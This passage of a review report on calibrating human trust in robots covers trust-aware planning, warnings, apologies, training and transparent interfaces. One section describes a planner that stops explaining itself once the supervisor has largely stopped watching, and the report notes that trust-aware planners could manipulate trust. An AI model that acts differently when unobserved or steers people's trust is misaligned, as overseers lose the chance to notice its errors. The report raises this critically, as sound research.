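(0.64 × 0.2) / (0.64 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.6) = 0.37.

If the operator's manager demands a report on every descent, both groups ask equally often and the probability stays at 0.64. The robot needs to know whether the manager demands these reports before it can interpret the question, and it could find out by asking.

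### Planning around trust

An estimate of trust is more useful if the robot can plan with it. Zahedi and Sreedharan review several systems that treat trust as a hidden state, which affects events but which the robot can't observe directly. One of them, OPTIMo, estimates trust in real time from whether the robot succeeded, whether the human intervened, and any ratings the human gave. Other researchers include trust in a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of model that Wang and colleagues' robot used to reason about hidden dangers. The robot keeps a probability for each possible level of trust, updates it after each action, and chooses actions partly for their effect on trust.

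On the stairs, such a robot might start with an easy flight while the operator watches. This takes longer than going straight to the inspection, but the operator's reaction gives the robot information about their trust, and a successful descent may raise it. A planner that acts on trust this way could also manipulate it.

Zahedi and Sreedharan's own model makes things easier by assuming that the robot knows the supervisor's level of trust, perhaps because it has asked. It also knows what the supervisor expects it to do, and it can choose between three kinds of plan:

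- a plan that matches the supervisor's expectations completely, if necessary after an explanation
- a compromise, which is cheaper but may still surprise the supervisor
- the cheapest plan, without any explanation

A supervisor who trusts the robot less is more likely to watch it and will stop it sooner if it does something surprising. The robot can therefore benefit from behaving as expected at first and switching to more efficient plans once it has built trust.

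A simplified example with invented numbers shows when it would switch. Suppose the robot can go down the stairs backwards in 6 minutes, which looks like a malfunction, or forwards in 10. Explaining the backward descent adds 2 minutes. If the supervisor is watching and has heard no explanation, they stop the robot, which wastes 8 minutes. If the probability that they are watching is m, an unexplained backward descent takes 6 + 8m minutes on average, and an explained one takes 8. Saying nothing is therefore faster on average when m is below 0.25.

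The robot therefore stops explaining itself just when the supervisor has almost stopped watching. That is efficient if going backwards is safe. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, but if it is wrong, the supervisor will have lost both chances to notice the error, by hearing an explanation or by watching. An operator could keep one of these chances by writing occasional checks into the work agreement that apply however much the supervisor trusts the robot.

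### Adjusting autonomy to inferred trust

*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) tested a robot that infers trust from messages alone. In a simulated search and rescue, a human and two robots evacuated victims from buildings after an earthquake. A gas leak in one building would explode unless someone dealt with it, and only the robots could detect it. The human could ask a robot what it was doing or tell it to go to a particular building. A robot with a more urgent task could obey or refuse.

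Their method estimates the rate at which each kind of message occurs. The rate depends on earlier messages, on whether the sender is the human and on how much the human trusts the robot:

rate = baseline × exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + …)

Each S is one of these factors, and each θ measures how strongly that factor affects the rate. For example, if trust on a ten-point scale has a θ of −0.2 for status questions, a rise in trust from 3 to 8 reduces the rate of questions to 37% of what it was.

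The θ values differ between people, so the researchers first measured them. Participants practised with two robots, one that followed conflicting instructions 90% of the time and one that followed them 10%, and rated their trust in each. During the later missions, the system calculated the probability of each level of trust from the timing of the messages.

When the relationship was stable, the robots matched their level of autonomy to this estimate of trust, so a trusted robot overruled the human more often. At the start, or after something had damaged trust, they also tried to build it by explaining their decisions and asking for confirmation before going against an order.

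Sixteen students played with these adaptive robots and with a baseline version whose autonomy stayed at a level based on the trust the students had reported after practice. With the adaptive robots, they avoided an explosion in almost every mission, significantly more often than with the baseline, and sent significantly fewer commands. Successful missions took about as long in both versions. The students rated the adaptive robots higher on all five survey questions, including trust in the robots' awareness of the situation. All 16 preferred the adaptive robots, though two still wanted a manual override.

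The adaptive robots differed from the baseline in both their changing autonomy and their explanations, so it is hard to tell which helped. A robot that always explained itself but never changed its autonomy might have done as well. Li and Zhang also did not check the inferred trust against participants' own ratings during the missions.

The increase in trust was probably deserved in this game, since the robots knew more about the gas. But matching autonomy to trust is safe only if the trust is accurate. On the stairs, this policy would give the robot more freedom because the operator expects a success rate of 0.71, although the robot's own estimate is 0.5. The robot should take more autonomy only when both the operator's trust and its self-assessment support it.

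### Speaking before a failure

Trust dampening means lowering people's expectations before a failure, so that they don't trust the system more than is warranted. Training can also do this before the work starts. Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment directly tested whether a machine can do it at the right moment. Overtrusting participants in the experiment didn't react to the reliability indicator on their screens.

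Okamura and Yamada therefore had the system monitor participants' choices and respond to poor ones with a trust calibration cue, a short signal that prompts the operator to reconsider. The researchers' definitions imply that a choice is poor if the participant relies on the machine when they would do better by hand, or works by hand when the machine would do better. The researchers tried four types of cue and found that simple ones, presented only when needed, significantly improved calibration during overtrust. Perkins and colleagues cite a later experiment by the same researchers in which verbal cues worked better than sounds or visual signals.

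Participants who switched to manual inspection in bad weather made fewer mistakes as a result. The indicator had contained the same information all along, which suggests that a message's timing can matter as much as its content.

The rule requires the robot's chance of success and the operator's. The experimenters controlled both in this study, but a robot would have to estimate them. If its self-assessment is wrong, it will interrupt good decisions and ignore bad ones. In Perkins and colleagues' experiment, a robot that wrongly predicted its own failure lost the cooperation of people who had been right to trust it.

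Another method predicts the effect of a message before giving it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which compares how likely the person is to rely on the machine with and without a message about the machine's confidence. If the message would not change that likelihood, the machine can stay silent. This is useful for a robot that talks, because a voice is harder for an operator to ignore than a figure on a screen.

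A warning doesn't have to be very persuasive to be useful. Suppose the operator who expects 0.71 treats the robot's figure of 0.5 as if it were the average result of n further descents. Their new estimate is

(10 + 0.5n) / (14 + n),

which is below 0.68 if n is at least 3. The operator will therefore change their mind if they give the robot's report as much weight as three descents they have seen for themselves. The robot can help them decide how much weight it deserves by giving its reasons, such as the worn knee and the cracked step. "Be careful with me" gives them nothing to weigh.

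### What a repair should restore

After a failure, trust may fall too far, not far enough or by about the right amount. Trust repair, as this report uses the term, should restore it only to the level the system deserves. In most experiments, however, researchers measure how much trust comes back. The main strategies differ in how much they tell the operator about the next attempt:

| Strategy | What the robot might say after a fall | When it makes trust more accurate |
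| --- | --- | --- |
| Apology | "I'm sorry I fell." | When the operator didn't know that the robot could detect its own failure |
| Denial | "The map you gave me was out of date." | When it is true |
| Explanation | "I slipped because the step was wet." | When the operator can tell whether the cause is present next time |
| Promise | "I will do better." | When something has changed that makes the promise credible |
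| Change in authority | "I will ask you before each flight." | When the operator can see whether the robot keeps to the new limits |

A change in authority can also make delegation safer, as the agreement to halt at each landing did.

An explanation can help the operator trust the robot in some conditions and distrust it in others. Suppose the robot falls on its next descent. The operator has now seen eight successes and three failures, and the Beta model gives an expected success rate of 10/15, or about 0.67. This is just below the threshold, so the operator stops sending the robot anywhere.

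The robot then explains that all three failures happened on wet steps, where it has succeeded only once, while all seven descents on dry steps succeeded. If the operator starts from Beta(2, 2) for each surface, their estimates become:

- dry steps: 9/11, or about 0.82
- wet steps: 3/8, or about 0.38

They can now let the robot descend dry stairs on its own and drive it down wet ones themselves. If an apology brought their overall estimate back to 0.71, they would choose correctly on dry stairs but wrongly on wet ones. Without any trust repair, they would choose correctly only on wet stairs.

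### Sorry about the egg

Researchers have mostly tested apologies. In a 2016 experiment, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) had 21 people make an omelette with a humanoid robot, BERT2, that handed them polystyrene eggs. *Believing in BERT* reports how they judged three versions of it:

| Version | Behaviour | Average trust (1–5) | People who chose it for the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
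| A | Silent, dropped nothing | 2.57 | 6 |
| B | Silent, dropped an egg and tried another way of handing it over | 2.00 | 0 |
| C | Spoke, dropped an egg, apologised with a sad face and tried another way | 2.66 | 15 |

People trusted the apologetic robot significantly more than the silent one that made the same mistake, and about as much as the one that made no mistake. They preferred the apologetic robot even though working with it took about 50% longer and its speech recognition failed in at least nine sessions.

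Version C deserved no more trust with eggs than version B, and less than version A. But besides apologising, it asked whether people were ready for each egg and warned them before trying a new method, so they may have had good reason to find it easier to work with. The experiment can't separate the value of this information from the effect of the sad face.

The face did affect people's honesty. When version C asked whether it had got the job, some felt unable to say no, and one said yes before choosing version A on the questionnaire. Another wrote "emotional blackmail" in his notes. If operators answer falsely to spare the robot's supposed feelings, a robot that estimates trust from their answers will overestimate it.

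### A robot dog asks for a second chance

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) followed the same people through a robot's success, failure and apology, whereas the omelette experiment compared trust across robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a small screen and a speaker. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a storage area in the other.

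In each task, the robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, as the researchers had arranged, and responded with a sad face, an apology and a request for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event. Their average rating before working with the robot was 65.3.

| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | After a pause to reflect | Share of the loss recovered by the apology |
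| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 | 38% |

Every participant received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without it. Some people may have given higher ratings because the shock of the failure had worn off, or because they guessed what an apology was supposed to do.

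On the individual questions, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication returned to the high 70s after the apology in the fetching task, while ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Most of the recovery was therefore in how people felt about dealing with the robot. The apology gave no reason to expect better work, so even the smaller rise in perceived competence had little basis. The robot failed again in the second task.

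Participants seem to have judged the robot by its record, even though it apologised after both failures. After the first, 90% were willing to give it another chance at a similar task, but after the second, only 63% were. Some of those who refused said that two errors in two simple tasks meant it wasn't reliable enough for construction work.

The apology may also have had the opposite effect on sceptics. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but several said that on a noisy building site, with little time, they would prefer the robot to act at once or explain what went wrong. Naderi and colleagues recommend that a robot combine an apology with a correction or with evidence, such as a photograph of the bricks it has counted. An operator could then check the count and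 judge more accurately how far to trust that answer.

### Giving back control

A robot can also damage trust by exceeding its authority, even when it does its job well. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether a robot could repair this damage by giving up some of its control. Thirty people each led a simulated rescue team with two robots. RescueBot explored by itself, while HelperBot followed the participant's orders. About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot took HelperBot for its own task without asking.

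RescueBot then promised all participants that it would do better. For half of them, it also reduced its own autonomy. For instance, it recommended clearing some stones and asked for a decision, instead of announcing that it would clear them. These participants also had a new button that stopped RescueBot from requesting HelperBot's help.

| Repair | Average trust before the incident | After the incident | At the end of the mission | Change after the repair |
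| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 | −1.4 |
| Promise and change in authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 | −5.9 |

Neither repair restored any trust on average, and the difference between the groups was not significant. With 15 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The final ratings also covered much more than the repair. Participants gave them at the end of a mission that could last 30 minutes. During the mission, the simulation slowed down and the robots sometimes stood idle while waiting for a reply, and several participants complained about this. The incident may have been too mild for some participants to notice, and one said afterwards that the robots had acted entirely on his decisions.

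A lower trust score doesn't necessarily mean that the change in authority failed. Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it, so most of them wanted the control it gave them. An operator who can prevent a robot from exceeding its authority relies less on its promise, and can work with it safely while trusting it less. To judge the new arrangement, a researcher would need to know whether RescueBot kept within its limits and whether participants blocked the requests that would have harmed the mission, and the trust scores don't measure either.

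### Sharing the blame

The operator may also have contributed to a failure. Uchida, Minato and colleagues (2019) studied this in conversation, where a robot often misunderstands but a person can help by speaking more clearly. In *Who Is Responsible for a Dialogue Breakdown?*, 28 people in Japan talked for about ten minutes with ERICA, an android that looks like a woman. When the conversation broke down, it used neutral words to ask half of them to repeat themselves. With the other half, it shared the responsibility, first apologising for not hearing and later telling them to speak more clearly. If the problems continued, it sighed and sounded annoyed, which was intended to make them feel guilty.

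People in the second group accepted significantly more responsibility for the breakdowns and were more inclined to think they should improve how they spoke. They liked ERICA about as much as the other group did and were keener to talk to it on another day. ERICA had to ask again 6.6 times on average, compared with 8.2 in the other group, but the difference was not significant, so there is no firm evidence that the method changed how people spoke.

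Uchida and colleagues didn't measure trust, so the experiment can't show whether the method restored any. It also raises a concern about accuracy, because ERICA followed a fixed list of phrases. The number of earlier breakdowns determined whether it blamed itself or the person, regardless of who had caused the latest one. The researchers say the robot's limited understanding of language generally causes the breakdowns. Someone who accepts the blame for the machine's mistakes will think it more capable than it is.

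ERICA had better information available. Its software gave each piece of recognised speech a confidence score, and distinguished words it couldn't make out from recognised words that didn't fit its script. It could have asked for clearer speech only in the first case, and admitted in the second that it had no suitable reply. A robot on the stairs can use its log to divide responsibility in the same way. If the operator cleared a landing without opening the picture, the robot should point this out, because the operator can correct it next time. If the robot's knee gave way on a step that the operator had checked properly, it should report only the knee failure.

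## What does training the operator add?

A robot's warning or apology reaches the operator in the middle of a job, when there may be little time to think about it, whereas training happens beforehand. An instructor can tell operators where a machine fails, let them practise talking to it or watch it work, and stage failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Training might make operators' trust more accurate, or make them better at the job. In the most detailed experiment on the subject, one kind of training kept trust steady and a different kind improved performance.

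### Three ways to prepare a drone crew

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of training in 30 teams of three. Each team flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. Two participants served as navigator and photographer. They believed the third member, the pilot, was a computer program with limited language skills, but it was a person in another room following a script.

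The team communicated by text chat, and every photograph took several messages. The navigator gave the pilot the target and any restrictions on the route, such as a maximum airspeed. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera. Once the photographer reported a good picture, the team moved on.

Every team spent 30 minutes on slides and 40 minutes on a practice mission guided by a researcher. Ten teams received each version of the training:

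- *Control training* covered the workstations, the roles and the usual sequence of messages.
- *Coordination training* also covered what information each teammate could see, and encouraged people to share it. In the practice mission, the pilot set an example by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60.
- *Calibration training* included a warning that the pilot was "still in development" and prone to mistakes, so people would need to be persistent with it. In the practice mission, the pilot was slow to respond, and the researcher told participants to resend their message because it might be malfunctioning.

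Calibration training is a form of trust dampening in which an instructor, rather than the machine, lowers the operator's expectations. After training, each team flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and the other four had two each. Johnson and colleagues distinguish automation failures, which affect the equipment, from autonomy failures, in which the autonomous pilot misunderstands or behaves wrongly.

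| Mission | What went wrong | Type | What the team had to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The photographer lost the flight data | Automation | Get the data from a teammate |
| 2 | The pilot did not understand a message and kept asking for the information | Autonomy | Keep sending accurate information |
| 3 | The pilot lost the flight data | Automation | Send it the data |
| 3 | The pilot used the wrong speed and altitude | Autonomy | Keep correcting it |
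| 4 | The pilot lost some data and left before the photograph | Both | Send the data and correct the pilot |
| 4 | The photographer could not send messages to the pilot | Automation | Send them through the navigator |
| 5 | All the screens went off in turn and came back | Automation | Agree on the settings early |
| 5 | A simulated hijacker flew the drone to an enemy location while the pilot's messages claimed it was on course | Autonomy | Report it to an outside intelligence contact |

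To overcome a failure, the team also had to get a good photograph of the target within a time limit of five and a half to ten minutes. The researchers excluded the mixed failure in mission 4 from their analysis.

### What the training changed

The article graphs the groups' averages without printing the values, but it gives p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect, so it indicates how strong the evidence is but not how big the effect was.

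| Measure | Coordination compared with control | Calibration compared with control | Coordination compared with calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the pilot after mission 5 | No significant difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) | Lower (p = 0.049) |
| Information offered per request | Higher (p = 0.030) | No significant difference (p = 0.517) | Higher (p = 0.006) |
| Efficiency at targets | Better (p = 0.007) | No significant difference (p = 0.173) | No significant difference (p = 0.160) |
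| Autonomy failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No improvement | Not reported |

Training had no significant effect on how many automation failures teams overcame (p = 0.853).

The trust result comes from a single statement, "I trusted the pilot", which participants rated on a five-point scale after the first and last missions. The calibration group's ratings stayed about the same. A longer questionnaire on the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity showed no significant effect of training.

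The efficiency score for each target started at 1,000 and lost one point for every second the drone spent near the target and another 200 for a missed photograph. The p-value for this measure probably overstates the evidence, because the analysis appears to have treated hundreds of targets as independent observations. Only ten teams received each kind of training, and a slow team is likely to be slow at many targets.

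Coordination training helped with autonomy failures, an unexpected result that needs replication. Johnson and colleagues had predicted that it would help with automation failures and that calibration training would help with autonomy failures, but neither prediction came true. They suggest that automation failures required unusual solutions, such as sending messages through a different teammate, whereas coordination training had covered only the routine exchange.

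### Should training aim for trust?

Calibration training did better on the trust rating, but coordination training did better on performance. Johnson and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the mismatch. Only the pilot could steer the drone, so when it failed, participants could either keep working with it or give up. In the stairwell, an error in trust does harm only if it changes the operator's choice, and the teams in the study had almost no choice to make. The researchers expect calibrated trust to matter more where people have an alternative, as the stairwell operator has with remote control.

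It is also unclear whether the steadier trust was more accurate. The pilot had the same scheduled failures in every group, and the study did not measure how much trust it deserved. The Beta model from the previous section shows what a warning should do. Suppose an unwarned operator starts at Beta(9, 1), expecting the robot to succeed 90% of the time, and a warned operator starts at Beta(7, 3), expecting 70%. Both then see seven successes and three failures:

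- unwarned: 16/20 = 0.80
- warned: 14/20 = 0.70

The warned operator's trust stays steady, as it did in the calibration group, and is more accurate if the true rate is 0.70. But it is still lower than the unwarned operator's trust, whereas the calibration group ended with higher trust than the others. More realistic expectations alone can't explain the calibration group's higher trust. Perhaps the other teams felt let down and judged the pilot more harshly than its record justified. Or the warning may have served as an excuse, as Wang and colleagues suspected the explanation did in Dzindolet's experiment.

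Another reason for caution is that participants gave the last rating after the mission in which the hijacked pilot sent them false messages. Calibration training encouraged persistence, which was the wrong response to that failure. Trust may stay steady after such an event because people have not learned enough from it.

A better goal for training is to improve the choices that depend on trust. Suppose a trainee faces ten simulated stairwells. In five, the robot's chance of success is 0.8, so sending it is worth 5 on average. In the other five, its chance is 0.5, so sending it is worth −2.5 on average. Remote control is always worth 2.

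| Trainee's policy | Average total |
| --- | --- |
| Always send the robot | 12.5 |
| Always use remote control | 20 |
| Send the robot only when its chance is 0.8 | 35 |

The total rewards the trainee for telling the two kinds of stairwell apart, which a general rating of trust in the robot cannot detect.

Coordination training might also help negotiation by making people more willing to answer a robot's questions. The pilot's prompt messages in a single practice mission seem to have changed how people communicated for the rest of the session. People in Lakhnati's virtual reality study often ignored robots' questions because they doubted the robots would understand a reply. Practising with a robot that asks early and acts on the answers might remove that doubt, though neither study tested this.

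### One faulty drone among four

Operators who supervise several machines also have to keep their trust in each one separate. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) describes the system-wide trust effect, a tendency to trust or distrust a system as a whole instead of judging each component.

The Beta model can show what the effect costs. Suppose four robots have each made ten descents. Three of them succeeded eight times and the fourth only twice. An operator who starts from Beta(2, 2) and judges them separately gets:

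- each good robot: 10/14, or about 0.71
- the faulty robot: 4/14, or about 0.29

This operator sends the three good robots and keeps the fourth back. An operator who combines all 40 descents estimates the chance of success at 28/44, or about 0.64, which is below the threshold of 0.68, and sends none. If each good robot's true chance of success is 0.8, keeping one back loses an average of 3 units each time it could have gone.

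The same three researchers studied the effect again in 2023, in the four-drone experiment described earlier, and found it only among people who had information about each drone's performance. In the results that de Visser and colleagues reproduce, participants without that information rated their trust about the same whether or not one drone was faulty.

Even so, the information helped. Among people with a faulty drone, those who knew about it got more answers right. They also trusted it much less than the other three and spent longer examining its images. When all four drones were perfect, informed participants trusted them much more and checked them much less often than uninformed participants did.

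In a second study, the researchers combined this information with scenario-based training, in which people practised with example situations. The combination also produced the best response times, but de Visser and colleagues give no separate figures for training alone, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

A failure in one robot is sometimes good evidence about the others. If a robot falls because its knee is worn, the operator has little reason to doubt a robot with a new knee. If it falls because of an error in shared navigation software, the operator should probably hold all four robots back. Training could teach operators to ask which kind of failure occurred before changing how they use the other robots.

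The way machines talk may also matter. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) reports an experiment with simulated smart homes that had either one voice for all the components or four separate voices. When one component became less reliable, people who heard a single voice changed their trust in all the components, while people who heard four voices lost trust only in the failing one. But the number of voices did not affect how people used the components, so in this experiment too, more precise trust did not lead to different behaviour.

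Training also has to allow for individual differences. Chung and Yang (2026), in *System-Wide Trust (SWT) Versus Component-Specific Trust (CST) in Multi-Agent Human–Agent Teams*, found that people vary considerably in how one machine affects their trust in another. Some showed assimilation bias, in which trust in a good machine moves towards trust in a bad one. Fewer showed contrast bias, in which a good machine seems even better beside a bad one. Advice to trust the good machines more would help people with assimilation bias but could lead those with contrast bias to trust them too much.

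### Learning by watching

Operators can also learn what a machine can do by watching it work without their direction. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied 16 missions based on a competition to find objects underground with teams of robots. Four were recordings of earlier runs in caves. The other 12 took place at a test site in Brisbane, where two expert operators each directed the robots through a course and then watched the robots search it on their own. During the unaided runs, the operators could only confirm the objects the robots had detected.

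The robots found 90 of 96 objects with an operator directing them and 81 without one, though the 81 seems to include two objects identified after time ran out. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions on a course with a narrow passage, where the robots found 14 of 16 objects with an operator and 7 without.

The operators each had experience of about 100 runs, but the unaided robots still surprised them. One said the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for". After watching the robots, the operators reported trusting them more and expected to intervene less. One recommended that new operators start by watching, and recalled an earlier run in a cave when operators who lacked confidence in the robots took control and caused them to roll over.

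Experts can still underestimate the robots after many runs, because an operator who takes over whenever they have doubts never finds out what the robot would have done. Suppose the operator in the stairwell has a Beta(3, 3) estimate of the robot's chance of success, with a mean of 0.5, when the true chance is 0.8. They drive every time, lose 3 units on each descent and learn nothing about the robot's ability. If a trainer has them watch the robot make ten descents and eight succeed, their estimate rises to 11/16, or about 0.69, and they start delegating. Overtrust is easier to correct through experience, because an operator who sends the robot too often will see it fail.

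Watching is less useful for learning about rare failures. A fault that causes one descent in 20 to fail has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten descents. Johnson and colleagues used staged failures, which can show operators such faults, and recommend including examples of the machine's shortcomings in training.

An operator also can't tell from a good result whether the robot had good judgement or was lucky. In one run, a four-legged robot avoided a playground where an operator thought it would almost certainly have fallen. The operator said that knowing the robot had sensed the danger would have raised their belief in its abilities. If the robot could have explained why it chose another route, the operator would have learned more from the run.

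These lessons come from interviews with two expert operators, and the study did not test whether they chose their later interventions better. The operators also always watched the unaided run after directing the robots, so the study cannot separate the effects of watching and extra practice. But after seeing the robots struggle with the narrow passage, one operator said such places seemed to need an operator's help, so the operators did not simply come to trust the robots everywhere.

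### Tutorials that show where a system fails

An organisation introducing a new AI tool is more likely to offer a short tutorial than seven hours in a drone simulator. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI agents for everyday tasks, cites earlier work in which tutorials helped people start using AI systems, reduced cognitive biases and improved their understanding of AI. It does not test whether a tutorial makes people's reliance on AI more accurate.

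Training may need to correct novices and experts in opposite directions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged the quality of tutors' responses with help from an AI system. Novices tended to rely on it too much and experts too little. Written explanations from the AI made people more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Experts working with the AI did no better than the AI alone or experts alone. A tutorial that mainly listed the AI's failures might therefore help novices but make experts even more reluctant to rely on the AI.

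Reducing overreliance can also make decisions worse. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time. Before a tutorial, people accept 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Afterwards, they accept 80% and 40%. If accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as correct decisions, the proportion of correct decisions is:

- before: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- after: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76

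People catch twice as many errors but also reject more good advice, so they make slightly fewer correct decisions overall. If the system were right only 60% of the time, the same change would raise correct decisions from 66% to 72%. An evaluation of a tutorial therefore needs to report how people respond to both right and wrong answers.

A further problem, raised in *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026), is that many methods for reducing overreliance assume people recognise when a question is beyond their competence. On the stairs, "check the picture if you are unsure" is little help to an operator who doesn't know what a dangerous crack looks like. The paper proposes making the system responsible for adapting to what the user can evaluate. A tutorial could test operators on pictures with known hazards and give the results to the robot, which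 could then ask someone else to check for the kinds of hazard each operator misses.

### After an update

Training teaches operators how a machine behaves at the time, and a later update can make what they learned wrong. Robinson and colleagues held their 12 missions on three consecutive days partly to limit software changes. One of their operators said the robots had improved greatly over the previous six to 12 months. Operators who had learned to distrust an earlier version would have had good reason to take over from it, but less reason to take over from the improved one.

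An update can also make a machine better overall while making the operator's choices worse. Suppose the stairwell operator's earlier estimates for dry and wet steps are correct and half the stairs are wet, which gives an overall rate of 60%. An update then changes how the robot walks:

| Surface | Chance before | Chance after | Operator's habit | Better choice now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
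| Dry | 0.82 | 0.60 | Send the robot | Remote control |
| Wet | 0.38 | 0.75 | Remote control | Send the robot |

The overall rate rises to 67.5%, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise an improvement. But the operator's habits are now wrong on both surfaces. On dry steps, they would need to see about 20 more descents before their estimate fell below 0.68, and they would lose an average of 2 units on each one. They never send the robot down wet steps, so they would not discover that it had improved there.

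Coordination training may survive an update better than specific knowledge of where a machine fails, because the habit of answering a robot promptly and offering information early doesn't depend on the robot's exact success rate. The experiments described here don't test that. Johnson and colleagues note that the pilot in their study did not learn over time, unlike some real autonomous agents.

A work agreement could suspend the robot's permissions after an update until it has completed test descents on wet and dry steps while the operator watches. The number of tests needed depends on how much weight the operator gives the old record. If they give it full weight, they would need about 35 wet descents at the new success rate to bring their estimate above 0.68. If they discard it and start again from Beta(2, 2), 11 would be enough. Starting again makes sense if the update changed how the robot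 walks, but not if it only changed how it labels photographs, so the operator also needs to know what the update changed.

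## Which interfaces support the exchange?

An operator can learn from a list of changes what an update did to a robot. While the robot is descending stairs, the operator also needs to know what it is doing and whether it is keeping to the agreement. This information may come from a screen, a voice, an image laid over the real stairs or the robot's own movements. If operators have to read too much, they may miss the moment to step in.

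### What the robot is doing, why, and what it expects

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what such an interface should contain. They define transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model builds on Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The model also has three levels:

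| Level | What the interface shows | Example from the stairwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | "On the second step, heading for the first landing" |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it is working within | "Keeping to the wall because the third step is cracked and my left knee is worn" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Chance of reaching the landing: 0.5, from 200 simulations that assume dry steps" |

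Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result. An operator who learns that the robot is about to use the third step and has an even chance of falling can stop it without knowing why. They do need the reason to decide what to do next, because the robot may be able to step over a crack, but a faulty knee would still be a problem on other steps.

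Chen and colleagues expect transparency to lower trust in an unreliable agent. They judge an interface by whether operators accept the agent's correct suggestions and override its incorrect ones. They also count it as an error when the operator rightly overrides the agent but then makes a different mistake. An operator who sees only a low chance of success might make this mistake by driving the robot onto the same cracked step.

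More information also gives the operator more to read. Designers can reduce the reading by having the machine do the calculations and show the results through the thickness of a line or the size of an icon. The stairwell robot could draw its planned route as a line that thins where its footing is less certain. The operator would see the weak point at a glance but would still have to look elsewhere for the cause.

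### Does more information improve decisions?

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested three versions of an interface, each showing a different amount of information. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles of any type ("UxVs") with help from a software agent, which recommended one plan for each mission and offered an alternative. They completed eight missions with each version. In three of those eight, the agent's recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

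The simplest version showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, and the last also marked what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports the results below, except for the first row and the last column, which are calculated from the review's figures.

| Interface | Correct recommendations accepted | Incorrect recommendations rejected | Correct decisions overall |
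| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants with the simplest version did only slightly better than if they had always accepted the first choice, which would have been right 62.5% of the time. Reasons helped participants both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Information about uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad advice.

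Workload and response time did not increase. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest version than with the simplest, but they also rejected more of its mistakes.

The reasons and uncertainties on the screen were always accurate, so the experiment does not show what happens when a robot is confidently wrong.

Other experiments in Bhaskara's review had less consistent results. Wright and colleagues had an agent recommend route changes for a convoy. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also gave the age of the report, the improvement disappeared. Wright and colleagues suggest that the age created ambiguity, since participants had to work out for themselves whether an hour-old report of fog still mattered. A robot could explain why the age matters, for example by saying that its picture of the stairs is an hour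 old and the steps may have become wet since then.

Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking participants questions. Participants understood the agent's reasons and likely results better when the interface showed predicted outcomes. When the interface also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer significantly better than with the simpler versions. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies in which trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the interface also showed uncertainty.

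The experiments used different tasks and screens, and "high transparency" sometimes meant quite different things in them. Showing the machine's reasons has the best support. The evidence for showing its uncertainty comes largely from Mercado's experiment, but it deserves some weight because catching the machine's errors is a large part of calibrated trust.

### Asking questions offshore

In a conversation, an operator can ask for information that a display's designers didn't think to include. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), of Heriot-Watt University, describe conversational interfaces for supervising robots that inspect oil and gas platforms and wind farms. The supervisor is far away, can't see the robots and may lose contact with them for a time.

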